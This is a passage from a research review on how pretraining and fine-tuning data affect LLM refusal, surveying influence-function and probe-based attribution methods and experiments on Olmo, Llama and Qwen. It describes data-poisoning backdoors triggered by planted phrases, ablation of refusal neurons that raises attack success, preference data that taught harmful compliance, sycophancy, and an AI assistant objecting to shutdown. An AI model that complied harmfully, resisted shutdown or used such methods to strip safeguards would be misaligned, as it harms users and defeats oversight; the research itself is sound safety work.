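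The order of the training text also mattered. Two further models were trained on the same safety text and filtered web text, but in opposite orders. The one trained on the safety text last lost 2.6 points on AdvBench and 34.8 on XSTest, while the other lost 12.7 and 50.7. The basic result also held for a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, although its two versions started from different refusal rates.

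The effect may be small in fully trained models. When the extra 500 million tokens made up about 1% of the model's previous training, the safety copy lost 9.1 points less than the web copy. The advantage was 3.0 points at 0.1%, with large differences between runs, and only about half a point at about 0.01%, after 4 trillion tokens of earlier training. Using fewer extra tokens from the same starting point also weakened the effect, so it seems to depend on the amount of extra training relative to earlier training. The 1.1 billion tokens of Tülu 3 examples in Olmo 3's midtraining equal about 0.02% of its pretraining text, close to the level at which the effect nearly disappeared.

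The safety copy was not clearly safer either. A classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the two copies' answers were. The safety text preserved a general tendency to refuse, and the safety copy also refused more harmless requests that looked harmful.

### Bad documents planted in pretraining

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether unwanted behaviour learned in pretraining persists through later training. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which came from documents written to teach an unwanted behaviour. The behaviour varied between models. All the models then went through supervised fine-tuning and preference training, which included safety training.

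Three of the four behaviours persisted. Models still produced gibberish when a particular phrase appeared in the prompt, and most of them still repeated private text from the prompt when given a similar signal. They also kept a bias towards certain products and false facts, even without a signal. The fourth was complying with harmful requests when a signal was present, but the altered models gave no more unsafe answers than the unaltered ones.

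Zhang and colleagues found that the models had never reliably learned harmful compliance, even before post-training, so this result is not evidence that safety training removed it. Gibberish and repetition are simple to produce, but a harmful answer has to be coherent and respond to the request. These models had seen only about 5% of a normal amount of pretraining text, and their attempts at harmful answers often broke down into nonsense. A fully trained model might learn the behaviour from the same share of documents.

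The result is still relevant to crime-related web text. The planted documents were conversations in which an assistant complied with harmful requests, so they showed compliance far more directly than a court report or even a how-to guide would. If 0.1% of such text did not make these models more compliant, the same amount of ordinary crime writing is unlikely to make similar models more compliant. Crime writing might still add to what a model knows, but the experiment was not designed to measure that.

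### Does post-training create refusal?

The models tested here already had some basis for refusal before post-training. It remains unclear whether post-training mainly strengthens the mechanisms left by pretraining or builds new ones.

Yu and colleagues looked for those mechanisms in Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral. They searched each base model for a small set of neurons that could produce refusals on its own, and without which the model would comply with harmful requests. The sets they found contained less than 1% of the candidate neurons. Switching them off reduced refusals almost to zero and raised the attack success rate on HarmBench from 33–48% to around 90%. Switching off the same number of random neurons had a much smaller effect.

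The team then limited safety fine-tuning to these neurons. Llama 3's average attack success rate (ASR) on HarmBench fell from about 50% to 5.5%, compared with 20.3% when they trained the same number of random neurons. This supports the idea that safety training works best when it strengthens mechanisms the model already has. But training random neurons also reduced harmful answers substantially, so a model can also learn to refuse using other neurons. The targeted method did poorly on XSTest's harmful prompts, lowering Llama 3's ASR only from 64.5% to 62.0%. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered it to 50.5% but caused far more over-refusal.

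Other evidence suggests that post-training changes the mechanism. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared refusal directions before and after post-training in four model families, including the same versions of Qwen and Gemma that Kissane and colleagues used. Directions from post-trained models worked in their base models, as Kissane and colleagues had found, but directions from base models had little effect in the post-trained ones. If post-training had only strengthened the existing mechanism, the base models' directions should have worked in the post-trained models too.

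The evidence suggests that post-training selects and strengthens refusals that pretraining has already made possible, and also adds some new mechanisms. How much it adds probably varies. LLaMA 1 seems to have needed more new mechanisms than Gemma 2, and the result also depends on the particular fine-tuning examples. Selection through a response's opening words is well demonstrated for reasoning in Olmo 3, but for refusal it is still an inference. Strengthened refusals can also be lost, as they were in the models trained on arithmetic.

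Post-training changed knowledge much less. Du and colleagues traced where models store simple facts, such as which country a city is in, and found almost the same locations before and after. They did not test knowledge of crime, but the result fits Maini and colleagues' argument that alignment is not unlearning.

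## How training documents are scored for their influence on a behaviour

Researchers score every training document to find out which ones made a model more willing to help with harmful requests. Retraining the model without each of billions of documents in turn would take too much computation, so influence functions use calculus to estimate the effect of removing a document from a single trained model. Methods that need less computation compare the model's internal activations or use another model to score the documents.

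### Deriving the influence function

Let θ stand for the model's parameters and L(z, θ) for its loss on document z, which is low when the model assigns high probability to the document's tokens. Training on N documents looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss:

J(θ) = [L(z₁, θ) + … + L(z_N, θ)] / N

Now give one document z a small extra weight ε, so that training minimises J(θ) + ε L(z, θ) instead. Setting ε to −1/N would cancel the document's share of the average, which amounts to deleting it. At the lowest point of the loss, the slope is zero in every direction, so the new parameters θ(ε) satisfy

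∇J(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

The symbol ∇ denotes a gradient, a list of slopes with one entry per parameter. Differentiating this equation with respect to ε, at ε = 0, shows how the parameters respond to the extra weight:

H (dθ/dε) + ∇L(z, θ) = 0, so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

H is the Hessian, a table of how quickly each slope of J changes as each parameter changes. It measures how sharply the training loss curves, and therefore how firmly the training data as a whole holds each parameter in place. Multiplying the document's push on the parameters by the inverse, H⁻¹, gives how far they would move.

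The last step brings in the behaviour. Let f(θ) be a number that measures it, such as the log-probability of a particular answer. By the chain rule, the rate at which f changes with the document's weight is

influence(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

where ᵀ means multiplying matching entries of the two lists and adding up the results. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, use this form, in which a positive score predicts that giving the document more weight will increase f.

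Suppose a model has two parameters and was trained on 100 documents. The Hessian of its loss has 4 and 0.5 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the loss curves eight times as sharply along the first parameter as along the second. The function f is the log-probability of a harmful answer. It rises by 1 for each unit increase in either parameter, so ∇f = (1, 1).

| | Document A | Document B |
|---|---|---|
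| Gradient of the document's loss | (−2, 0) | (0, −1) |
| Score from the gradients alone, −∇fᵀ∇L | 2 | 1 |
| Score with the inverse Hessian | 0.5 | 2 |
| Predicted change in f if deleted (ε = −0.01) | −0.005 | −0.02 |

Document A appears twice as influential as document B when only the gradients are compared. Multiplying by the inverse Hessian divides the first entry by 4 and the second by 0.5, which makes B four times as influential as A. The order reverses because A's larger gradient is on a parameter that the training data constrains more tightly. Deleting B should lower the log-probability of the harmful answer by 0.02, making that answer about 2% less likely.

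The derivation assumes that training reached the lowest point of the loss and that the change in a document's weight is infinitesimal. Large models stop training well before that point, and deleting a document is a larger change. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, acknowledge that influence functions poorly match the results of retraining neural networks. They treat the scores as estimates of roughly how the model would respond if its parameters had to stay close to their trained values, and they expect the scores to miss larger reorganisations during training.

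### Making the calculation affordable

The Hessian H of a model with 7 billion parameters has 49 quintillion entries, making it far too large to store, let alone invert. Older methods avoid writing it out by solving iteratively for the product of H⁻¹ and a gradient. This can take thousands of steps, each requiring about as much computation as a gradient.

Grosse and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which ignores interactions between layers. Within each layer, it replaces the full curvature table with two much smaller ones. One describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other describes how the gradients at its outputs vary together. EK-FAC then corrects the estimated curvature along the directions these tables define. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full table would have about 281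 trillion entries, while the two smaller ones have about 17 million each.

In a case study, *Usable XAI* (2024) also saves work by computing the product of the behaviour's gradient and the approximate inverse Hessian only once. It then multiplies the result by each document's gradient, layer by layer, and adds up the layers. Using EK-FAC, Grosse and colleagues scored documents for models of up to 52 billion parameters, about as accurately as the older methods. They included only the multilayer perceptron layers and searched only part of the pretraining text, so they probably missed some of the most influential documents.

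EK-FAC makes the Hessian manageable, but researchers still have to compute a gradient for every document, and each gradient has one number for every parameter it covers. Gradient projection makes each gradient much shorter by multiplying it by a fixed random matrix, which roughly preserves the angles between gradients. Researchers can store the shortened gradients and reuse them for any later question about the model. If each shortened gradient has d numbers, the error in the cosine similarity between two of them is around 1/√d, or 0.09 for 128 numbers and 0.004 for 65,536.

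TrackStar, from Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, combines projection with several corrections. It processes the gradient of each document, and of the query (the answer to be explained), as follows:

G(z) = R^(−1/2) P [∇L(z, θ) / √V]

Dividing by √V scales down the gradient components that are usually large. P is the random projection that reduces the gradient to 65,536 numbers. R replaces the Hessian and is small enough to compute with because it applies only to the projected gradients. The team estimated R partly from the queries themselves, which reduces the effect of features that all the queries share, such as the wording of a question template. The score is the cosine similarity between G(document) and G(query). Cosine similarity ignores length, so a document can't rank highly for every query just because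 its gradient is large.

Chang and colleagues applied TrackStar to a model with 8 billion parameters and its whole pretraining corpus of 160 billion tokens. They also showed that small tests can be misleading. They tested TRAK, an earlier projection method, on finding sentences that state a given fact. On a scale where 1 means a correct sentence always comes first, TRAK scored 0.401 when choosing from about 300 candidates but 0.001 when searching 19.6 million sentences.

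### Comparing activations

Activation methods skip document gradients altogether. They run each document through the model and record the activations. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, designed one for preference training. Their method runs the preferred and the rejected answer in each training example through the model as it was before preference training and averages the activations over each answer's tokens. Subtracting one average from the other gives the direction in which the example pushes the model:

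v(example) = ā(prompt, preferred answer) − ā(prompt, rejected answer)

The behaviour gets a vector in the same way, by comparing the answer that the model gives after preference training with the one it gave before:

v(behaviour) = ā(prompt, new answer) − ā(prompt, old answer)

An example's score is the cosine similarity between its vector and the behaviour vector. A score near 1 means the example pushes the model in the direction it changed, and a negative score means the example pushes it the other way. The researchers averaged the behaviour vector over 150 prompts and used activations from a single layer. To choose that layer, they added the vector to the model's activations at different layers and picked the one where it produced the behaviour most strongly.

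A linear probe needs no preference pairs, so it also works for ordinary documents. It starts from two sets of texts, one that shows a trait and one that does not. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses 5,000 texts of each kind per concept and takes the difference between the average activations, μ⁺ and μ⁻, scaled to length 1. The refusal directions found in base models came from the same calculation. A document's score is the projection of its mean activation onto this direction:

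v = (μ⁺ − μ⁻) / |μ⁺ − μ⁻|, score(d) = v · ā(d)

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) show in *Concept Influence* how this score relates to the influence function. They begin with an influence function whose f is the strength of the model's activation along v. They then drop the Hessian, as if the loss curved equally in all directions, and drop the terms that link the parameters to the activations. What remains is roughly proportional to

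v · [a(document's answer) − a(model's own answer)]

The simple probe score leaves out the second term, which matters when a document resembles what the model already writes. If a document's answer scores 5 along v and the model's own answer to the same prompt scores 4.8, the simple probe ranks the document highly, although training on it would probably change little. The other simplifications save time, but the terms they drop are not guaranteed to be small.

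### Having a language model read each document

A language-model judge can score training data without access to the model under study. Xiao and Aranguri had a judge rate the toxicity of the preferred and rejected answers in each pair, then ranked the pairs by the difference. The same approach would work for pretraining documents, much as judges are used to filter web pages.

A judge's score depends only on the text and the instructions, so a document gets the same score whichever model trained on it. A judge can also miss documents whose effect is unrelated to their apparent content. For instance, the edited midtraining documents made the word "chicken" a cue for reasoning, but a judge looking for lessons in reasoning would have had no grounds to pick out that word.

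### What the methods cost

Two of these studies directly compared the time or money that methods require. Kowal and colleagues timed their methods on 1,000 training examples, and Xiao and Aranguri calculated the cost of ranking 378,341 preference pairs.

| Method | Time for 1,000 examples | Cost for 378,341 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function with EK-FAC | 1,161 seconds | not tested |
| Projected gradients (LESS) | not tested | $320 |
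| Activation shifts, cosine similarity | not tested | $30 |
| Probe, minus the model's own answer | 142 seconds | not tested |
| Simple probe | 57 seconds | not tested |
| Language-model judge | not tested | $500 |

LESS is a gradient method designed for choosing fine-tuning examples. The $30 figure for activation shifts excludes the cost of building the behaviour vector. To find their 150 prompts, Xiao and Aranguri generated 8,000 candidates and sampled 100 answers to each, with and without an added instruction, from the model before and after preference training. A language model then rated all 3.2 million answers. This cost would also apply to LESS, which relied on the same 150 prompts, but not to the judge. Scoring more examples is cheap once the vector exists.

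Scoring pretraining data takes much more computation. Matlin and colleagues' study of Olmo 3 used about 37,000 hours of processor time, including labelling the corpus and checking the results, and scored only about 0.4% of the corpus's unique documents. That much processor time would cost more than $90,000 at the $2.50 an hour that Xiao and Aranguri assume for a slightly older processor.

### Averaging scores by topic and format

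A single document's score is noisy because it relies on approximations and because documents interact during training. Averaging the scores of many similar documents reduces the random error. If the errors are independent, an average of 10,000 scores has one-hundredth of the random error of a single score. Averaging does not remove errors that the documents share, such as a bias towards pages with the same vocabulary as the query.

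Matlin and colleagues used this approach to find out which parts of the pretraining corpus support social reasoning, such as judging what someone feels or intends. They sampled up to 10,000 documents from each of WebOrganizer's 576 pairings of topic and format, 5.68 million in all. TrackStar scored each document against the questions in four tests. SocialIQA covers social reasoning and ARC-Challenge covers scientific reasoning, while two parts of MMLU cover knowledge of the social sciences and of science and mathematics. For each test, the score of a pairing is

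score(pairing) = average of s(d, q) over every document d in the pairing and every question q in the test

The study depended on Olmo 3's open training data. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) explains that influence scores are meaningful only if researchers can confirm that the model trained on the scored documents.

The training text that most influenced performance on SocialIQA differed from the text that most influenced the other tests. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) report on the project page, *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, that across the 576 pairings, SocialIQA's scores had a correlation of at most 0.22 with those of any other test, while the other three tests had correlations of 0.76 to 0.86 with one another. The most influential pairing for SocialIQA was Literature in the Customer Support format, which scored 16 standard deviations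 above the mean for SocialIQA but below the mean for the other three tests. Documents in this pairing are short and full of dialogue, which may explain their connection with social reasoning better than either label does.

These are averages per document, and the largest pairing in the corpus is more than 100,000 times the size of the smallest. A rare pairing can therefore have the highest average and still contribute little to the model overall. To estimate a pairing's total contribution, one would have to multiply its average by the number of documents it contains, including repeats in the training mix.

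The team then checked the scores by unlearning, which is further training to make a model lose what it learned from chosen documents. For each topic, they had the Olmo 3 base model unlearn either the most influential documents or a random selection from the same topic. They ran every comparison three times, making 72 pairs of models for each test. Unlearning the influential documents lowered accuracy on SocialIQA by a median of 1.6 percentage points more than unlearning random ones. The difference was only 0.20 points for science and mathematics knowledge and 0.17 for the social sciences, neither clearly different from zero. On ARC-Challenge, unlearning random documents lowered accuracy slightly more.

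The scores clearly passed this check on one test out of four. Unlearning also gives weaker evidence than retraining, because it disrupts a finished model. The method could be applied to crime-related text, with refusals in place of test questions, but since its results here were mixed, any new result would need the same kind of check.

### Resemblance mistaken for cause

A document can score highly because it resembles the query, even if it did little to produce the behaviour. In *DATE-LM*, a set of tests for attribution methods, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) measured how much this can harm the search for harmful training examples. They hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless conversations and had each method rank them all. In a harder version, the harmless set also included safe answers to toxic prompts, such as refusals. The scores below summarise precision and recall,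 and a score of 1 means that every unsafe example ranked above every harmless one.

| Method | Ordinary harmless examples | With safe look-alikes added |
|---|---|---|
| Activation similarity, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| LESS, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.695 | 0.481 |
| EK-FAC, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.609 | 0.334 |
| WildGuard, a safety classifier | 0.827 | 0.817 |

The attribution methods often confused refusals with compliance when both answered the same sort of request. This is a serious problem for research on harmful compliance, where the two kinds of example should have opposite effects. WildGuard, a safety classifier, lost hardly any accuracy, but the test favours it because methods get credit for finding examples that people had labelled unsafe, which is what a safety classifier learns to do. A mislabelled or innocent-looking example that caused harm would count against any method that found it.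 In a separate check, Jiao and colleagues removed the top 30 examples flagged by LESS and retrained the model, which made it safer.

Gradient similarity had mixed results in DATE-LM's other tests. For choosing pretraining documents, a classifier that rates educational value led to slightly better models, with an average score of 50.6, compared with 50.3 for gradient similarity and 49.8 for random selection. The gradient method needed 11 times the computation of random selection, and the classifier only 1.07 times. Gradients were more useful for tracing facts after the researchers altered names in the documents, for example by replacing Microsoft with Google, so that the relevant documents could no longer be found just by matching names. On Llama 3.2 1B, gradient similarity then found 58% of the relevant documents in its top 50, compared with 24% for a keyword search. Activation similarity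 found 55%, so most of the advantage over keyword search did not depend on gradients.

Chang and colleagues found that keyword search was better than TrackStar at finding passages that state a fact, but TrackStar's passages had more influence on the model's answers. When they trained the model for one more step on each retrieved passage, TrackStar's choices raised the probability of the correct answer more. Some of those passages never stated the fact and only reinforced a general expectation, such as which names or places are common. A correct list of influential documents can therefore look irrelevant, so reading it is not enough to tell whether the method worked.

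### Small effects from many documents

Even accurate scores may not identify a small set of documents worth removing. Grosse and colleagues found that a few documents scored far higher than the rest, but that the total influence on an answer was spread over many documents. Blank and colleagues (2026) had the same problem with sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user too readily. Nautiyal (2026) reports in *Which Rollout Taught It That?* that the group found sycophancy spread so widely across the preference data that filtering it out would have meant discarding much of the dataset.

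Luo and colleagues tested whether high-scoring examples behave as the formula predicts. They scored fine-tuning examples for their influence on whether a model declines to answer questions that have no reliable answer. They then deleted the 2.5% of examples at one end of the ranking or doubled their weight, and retrained from the same starting point with the data in the same order. Across four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, the effects were unstable and sometimes the opposite of the prediction. Other weights did not produce a consistent pattern either.

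Rewriting the answers in the same examples worked much better than deleting the examples. Replacing the answers with statements that the question could not be answered made the models decline more often, and replacing them with direct answers made them decline less often. Both changes had more effect when made to high-scoring examples than to random ones. The scores were therefore useful for choosing which examples to rewrite, although they did not predict the effect of deletion. One possible reason is that the models could learn much the same thing from the remaining 97.5% of the data, so deletion removed little, while rewriting added something new.

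### The query can decide the answer

An influence score is always calculated for a particular quantity f, and a small change in f can produce a very different list of top-ranked documents. Suppose f is the log-probability of a detailed plan for a fake charity. Documents about charity fraud will probably rank highly because they make the details of the plan more predictable. If f is instead the log-probability of starting with "Sure" minus that of starting with "I'm sorry", the top documents may be conversations unrelated to charity fraud. A researcher could describe either query as tracing harmful compliance, even though the first is mostly about knowledge and the second is mostly about willingness.

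A document can also score highly mainly because it shares words with the answer being studied. Grosse and colleagues looked for documents that influenced an answer in which an AI assistant objected to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top documents only shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the answer, including one document about Anglican bishops in colonial America. For a model with 52 billion parameters, the top document was a science-fiction scene in which an AI called Hal pleads with the crew to stay. Tests on small models may therefore underestimate how well the method works on large ones.

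Kowal and colleagues try to reduce this dependence on wording by replacing the single answer with a direction learned from many texts. The result then depends on which texts are chosen. If every example of harmful compliance is about drugs and every harmless example is about cooking, the direction may mostly reflect whether a text is about drugs.

### When the model writes its own training data

In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own answers, so removing an early answer would slightly change the model and the later answers it trains on. An influence function that varies one document's weight while holding the others fixed leaves out this effect.

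Nautiyal built a test called BehaviorTrace, where the cause of a behaviour is known in advance. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained to produce the made-up word "QZXBT" when a prompt contained "frobnitz". Ten example answers introduced the association. Reinforcement learning then strengthened it by giving a bonus reward to some of the answers that contained the word, but only in the first 200 of 1,000 steps. In an earlier, closely matched set-up, retraining without the rewarded answers weakened the behaviour in all three runs, while removing the same number of other answers had no effect. An attribution method should therefore be able to find the rewarded answers.

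Several gradient methods found them more often than random guessing would, but the best did only about as well as ranking answers by the size of their gradient, with no reference to "QZXBT". In the three training runs, the best method was right for 40.4%, 39.2% and 42.1% of its top-ranked answers, and gradient size alone was right for 42.2%, 39.6% and 38.5%, compared with about 9% for random guessing. In this form of reinforcement learning, the model learns only from groups of answers whose rewards differ, and the bonus created such differences. Gradient size could therefore be used to identify the steps that had changed the model a lot, but not why they had changed it. Among the early steps in which the model was learning, every method did about as well as chance, partly because all the answers in a step shared a single gradient.

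Nautiyal then computed a separate gradient for each answer, using new answers because the training logs had not kept the original text. An answer's predictability under the model identified the behaviour at least as well as any gradient method did. After correcting for predictability, the main gradient method scored 0.486, 0.624 and 0.629 in the three runs, where 0.5 is chance. The second run's score fell from 0.624 to 0.526 when its model produced a fresh set of answers. A study with only one run and one set of answers could therefore have reported either success or failure.

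The gradient for the made-up word alone was more informative. Across the three runs, it had cosine similarities of 0.11 to 0.30 with a query built from places where the word occurred naturally in the model's answers, compared with −0.11 to about zero for a query that simply put the word at the start of a reply. Scoring individual words may therefore work better than scoring whole answers if the query comes from the right context. However, the test used one small model and one made-up word, and no single word marks the start of harmful compliance.

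## What attribution studies have found about harmful compliance

A brief search of the research literature found no study that traces harmful compliance to pretraining text, whether pages about crime or the web in general, though one may exist. Researchers have scored pretraining documents for their influence on factual recall, social reasoning and an AI assistant's objections to being shut down, but apparently not on its willingness to help with a crime. Attribution studies therefore offer no direct evidence for or against the claim that crime-related web text makes assistants more compliant.

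The available evidence concerns post-training data. Most of these studies check their attribution scores by removing suspect examples and retraining, which is feasible because fine-tuning sets are small. The results are hard to extend to web pages about crime, because a fine-tuning example usually shows an assistant complying with a request or refusing it, and a newspaper report of a burglary shows neither.

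### A compliance failure in Olmo 2

Xiao and Aranguri found that preference training had introduced a safety failure into Olmo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. Before preference training, the 7-billion-parameter model gave almost no harmful answers to their test requests. Afterwards it still refused nearly all of these requests when they stood alone, but it gave harmful answers 7.63% of the time when they came with a harmless instruction about the form of the answer. The 32-billion-parameter version did so about 25% of the time. Standard safety tests rarely include such instructions, but ordinary users often give them.

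The researchers found the failure without knowing what to look for. They took random samples of real user prompts and of preference pairs, measured how closely the change in the model's answer to each prompt matched the direction of each pair, and grouped similar cases. In one group, the model had learned to use more bold text, and in another it had begun to give longer replies to greetings. A third group contained harmful requests that the model used to refuse and now answered. Xiao and Aranguri also added their behaviour vector for this failure to the activations of the model before preference training. Harmful answers rose from 0% to 29% with a formatting instruction present but hardly changed without one.

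The failure could have arisen by accident from the way the Olmo team built its 378,341 preference pairs. For each prompt, the team collected answers from a pool of 20 models and had GPT-4o grade them against a rubric. The team used the highest-graded answer as the preferred one and picked the rejected one at random from the rest. If the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused, the pair trained the model to comply. The pairs that Xiao and Aranguri's method ranked highest followed this pattern, and the two researchers consider them mislabelled.

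Of the five top-ranked pairs that Xiao and Aranguri describe, four have prompts asking for crude or sexual comic writing about real or fictional people, and one has a prompt asking for a poem mocking a public figure's looks. None involves instructions for a crime. Whether the poem was mislabelled depends on the safety policy, since many people would accept it as satire. In one pair at the other end of the ranking, the preferred response refuses to write a sarcastic critique of a children's television programme, which looks like over-refusal. The ranking seems to depend more on whether a pair rewards compliance or refusal than on how dangerous the request is.

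The researchers tested whether the top-ranked pairs caused the failure by retraining the model with those pairs removed or with their preferred and rejected answers swapped. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers, based on 100 answers to each of 120 prompts with a formatting instruction. The model trained on the unchanged data gave harmful answers 7.6% of the time.

| Ranking method | 3,000 removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed | 3,000 swapped | 12,000 swapped | 30,000 swapped |
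|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.8 | 8.2 | 6.7 | 7.7 | 5.2 | 5.0 |
| Gradients (LESS) | 3.8 | 3.1 | 5.8 | 6.7 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| Activation shifts | 5.1 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 6.4 | 6.3 | 1.7 |
| Language-model judge | 3.5 | 3.9 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 4.6 | 3.7 |

Removing the 30,000 pairs that ranked highest by activation shifts reduced harmful answers by 63%, and swapping their labels instead reduced them by 78%. Removing only the top 3,000 pairs (0.8% of the dataset) halved the rate of harmful answers when the pairs were ranked by gradients or by the judge.

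Swapping 30,000 random pairs lowered the rate by 35%, so the 78% reduction is not all due to accurate attribution. Swapping so many pairs probably weakens everything that preference training teaches, including this failure. The small gaps between the ranking methods may be due to chance. Random removals gave rates between 6.7% and 8.2%, and the published confidence intervals don't cover chance differences between training runs, because the researchers calculated them by resampling the test prompts. The advantage over random removal is much clearer, since every ranking method did better at every size.

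After filtering, the model's scores for school mathematics and for following instructions stayed about the same. The share of harmless XSTest prompts it refused rose from 6.8% to 9.2%, which is within the margin of error. Swapping 30,000 labels lowered the mathematics score from 72.5% to about 68%, but swapping random labels lowered it by almost as much.

Xiao and Aranguri also looked at which of the 20 models had written the preferred answers in the top 3,000 pairs, then removed every pair containing an answer from the four most over-represented models. With a variant of their method that keeps the 150 behaviour vectors separate instead of averaging them, this cut harmful answers to 1.17%, a reduction of 85%. However, those four models wrote almost a quarter of all the preferred answers, so this removed far more data than the other filters did, and they did not compare it with removing four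 models at random. The four models identified using the judge were entirely different from the four identified using the averaged vector, and removing either set cut the rate of harmful answers by more than half, so the problem was probably spread across many of the source models.

This is the strongest evidence that ordinary training data, with nothing planted in it, can cause harmful compliance, but it covers only one behaviour in one family of models. The same search in Olmo 3 found a group of harmful role-play requests on which the rate of harmful answers rose from 39.3% before preference training to 70.0% after. Xiao and Aranguri did not retrain Olmo 3 to find out which preference pairs caused the increase.

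### Habits that filtering could not remove

Filtering fine-tuning data may work for refusal and fail for most other behaviours. In a 2026 post, Rosser and Lee tried to remove seven habits that Olmo 3 shows after supervised fine-tuning. The model uses bold text, presents both sides of an issue, cites ethical theories, leans liberal, favours the Chinese Communist Party's positions, tells users that their feelings are valid, and refuses potentially harmful requests while steering the user elsewhere. Only the last habit concerns whether the model helps with something harmful.

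To make retraining practical, they used 25,000 examples, about 1% of the fine-tuning set for the Think version. They also trained only an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a model whose own weights stay fixed. They scored every example with EK-FAC, activation shifts, a linear probe and a language-model judge. For each habit, they removed the highest-scoring 10% of examples, and in a second round the highest-scoring 25%, then retrained the adapter. They compared it with an adapter trained after removing the same number of examples at random.

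For six of the seven habits, removing targeted examples generally did no better than removing random ones. Removing the 10% of examples that each method scored highest did not make the model tell users less often that their feelings were valid, even though only about 0.2% of the examples contain "valid" together with a word such as "feeling" or "concern". Removing examples chosen by the probe seemed to work for citing ethical theories, but the adapter trained after that removal had trained badly and behaved like the base model on every other habit too.

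Refusal was the exception, because removing the examples that the judge or the probe scored highest made the model refuse less often, and removing random examples did not have the same effect.

Rosser and Lee then trained adapters on narrow subsets of the data. An adapter trained only on coding problems picked up most of the habits, including the liberal lean and the both-sides framing, although coding problems contain little that would teach either. Refusal did not increase. When the researchers added the top 25% of refusal examples to the coding data, refusal returned and exceeded its level in the adapter trained without the top 10%. Removing these examples lowered refusal and adding them back raised it, which is good evidence that they taught the model to refuse.

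Rosser and Lee suspect that the base model already contains most of the other habits as part of an assistant character. Almost any fine-tuning on conversations would then bring out the whole character, even if the examples barely resembled a particular habit. The base model could have learned this character from the many example answers and reasoning in Olmo 3's midtraining text. When they repeated two of the removal tests on a version of the model from before midtraining, filtering worked somewhat better, especially for the comment about feelings. This supports their explanation, though they note that the habits could also come from subtle cues spread across all the fine-tuning examples.

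In another test, starting the base model's reasoning with "Okay" brought most of the habits closer to their level after fine-tuning but did not increase refusal. This fits less easily with Wang and colleagues' earlier finding that "Okay" after a blank line made the same base model refuse more harmful prompts. The two studies used different prompts and scoring. Rosser and Lee's rubric scored answers on whether they both refused and redirected the user, so a base model that refuses without redirecting could score poorly on it but well on a simple count of refusals.

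If the refusal result holds in larger experiments, a developer could accidentally weaken an assistant's refusals by filtering out a recognisable set of training examples. A manner of speaking, such as reassuring people about their feelings, would be harder to change by filtering.

### Checking the methods on known bad data

The scoring methods could have caused the failures, so Rosser and Lee also tested the methods on data where they knew which examples were harmful. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. Fine-tuning on the mixture caused emergent misalignment, with 18.72% of answers to unrelated questions judged misaligned. They then used each method to remove the 6,000 examples it scored highest.

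| Method | Bad examples removed, out of 6,000 | Misaligned answers after retraining (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.72 |
| Random removal | 3,019 | 13.94 |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.15 |
| Activation shifts | 4,058 | 6.14 |
| Linear probe | 4,583 | 2.65 |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 0.00 |
| Removal by known source | 6,000 | 0.00 |

The judge removed nearly all the bad advice and eliminated the misalignment, while EK-FAC did only slightly better than chance. The methods can therefore work, at least when the bad examples are all of one kind and look different from the rest. A judge can easily recognise risky financial advice among everyday conversations. The test on habits had no known group of examples like this.

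EK-FAC removed more of the bad examples than activation shifts did but left about twice as much misalignment. Some bad examples must therefore contribute more to misalignment than others, unless the difference comes from chance variation between training runs or from the harmless conversations each method removed.

The small scale of the experiment may partly explain why filtering failed to remove the other habits. Rosser and Lee had a judge check whether each model's answers were usable replies from an assistant. The finished Think model passed 98% of the time, the model fine-tuned with their adapter 49% and the base model 14.5%. Their fine-tuned model gave usable replies only half as often as the finished one, so filtering might affect a fully trained model differently. An adapter also changes a model less freely than full training does, and the sample contained only 1% of the fine-tuning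 data.

One commenter thought the post's title was mildly misleading, and an author then agreed that the work is not relevant to pretraining. The results therefore do not show that filtering web pages before pretraining would fail.

Another commenter challenged the result for bold text. Rosser and Lee had stripped the bold markers from training documents and found that the model used bold just as often. In the commenter's quick replication, removing bold from the right examples reduced the model's use of it. The commenter also found bold in 69% of the base model's answers, compared with the 29% reported in the post, possibly because the questions differed. The replication relied on Claude and may contain errors.

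### What refusal examples change inside a model

The examples that teach refusal can also have side effects. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) examined how 200 fine-tuning examples affected Llama 3.2, a 3-billion-parameter assistant that refused only 62.7% of harmful prompts. Half of the examples showed a refusal of a harmful request, and half showed an answer to a harmless one.

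The team first built a simple model of what makes Llama refuse. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into features that each ideally respond to one recognisable kind of content. They kept 75 features, out of 12,288, that responded differently to harmful and harmless prompts. They then fitted a weighted sum of these features to predict the probability that Llama's answer would begin "I can't". Finally, they took one training step on each example and measured how the weights in this sum changed.

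Many features that respond to harmful content predicted compliance. One responds to requests to characterise religious and ethnic groups, and another to text that stereotypes protected groups as inferior, so the researchers concluded that Llama's safety training has gaps in these areas. Other features are harder to interpret. One responds to requests for both conspiracy stories and email subject lines, and its weight may reflect the email requests.

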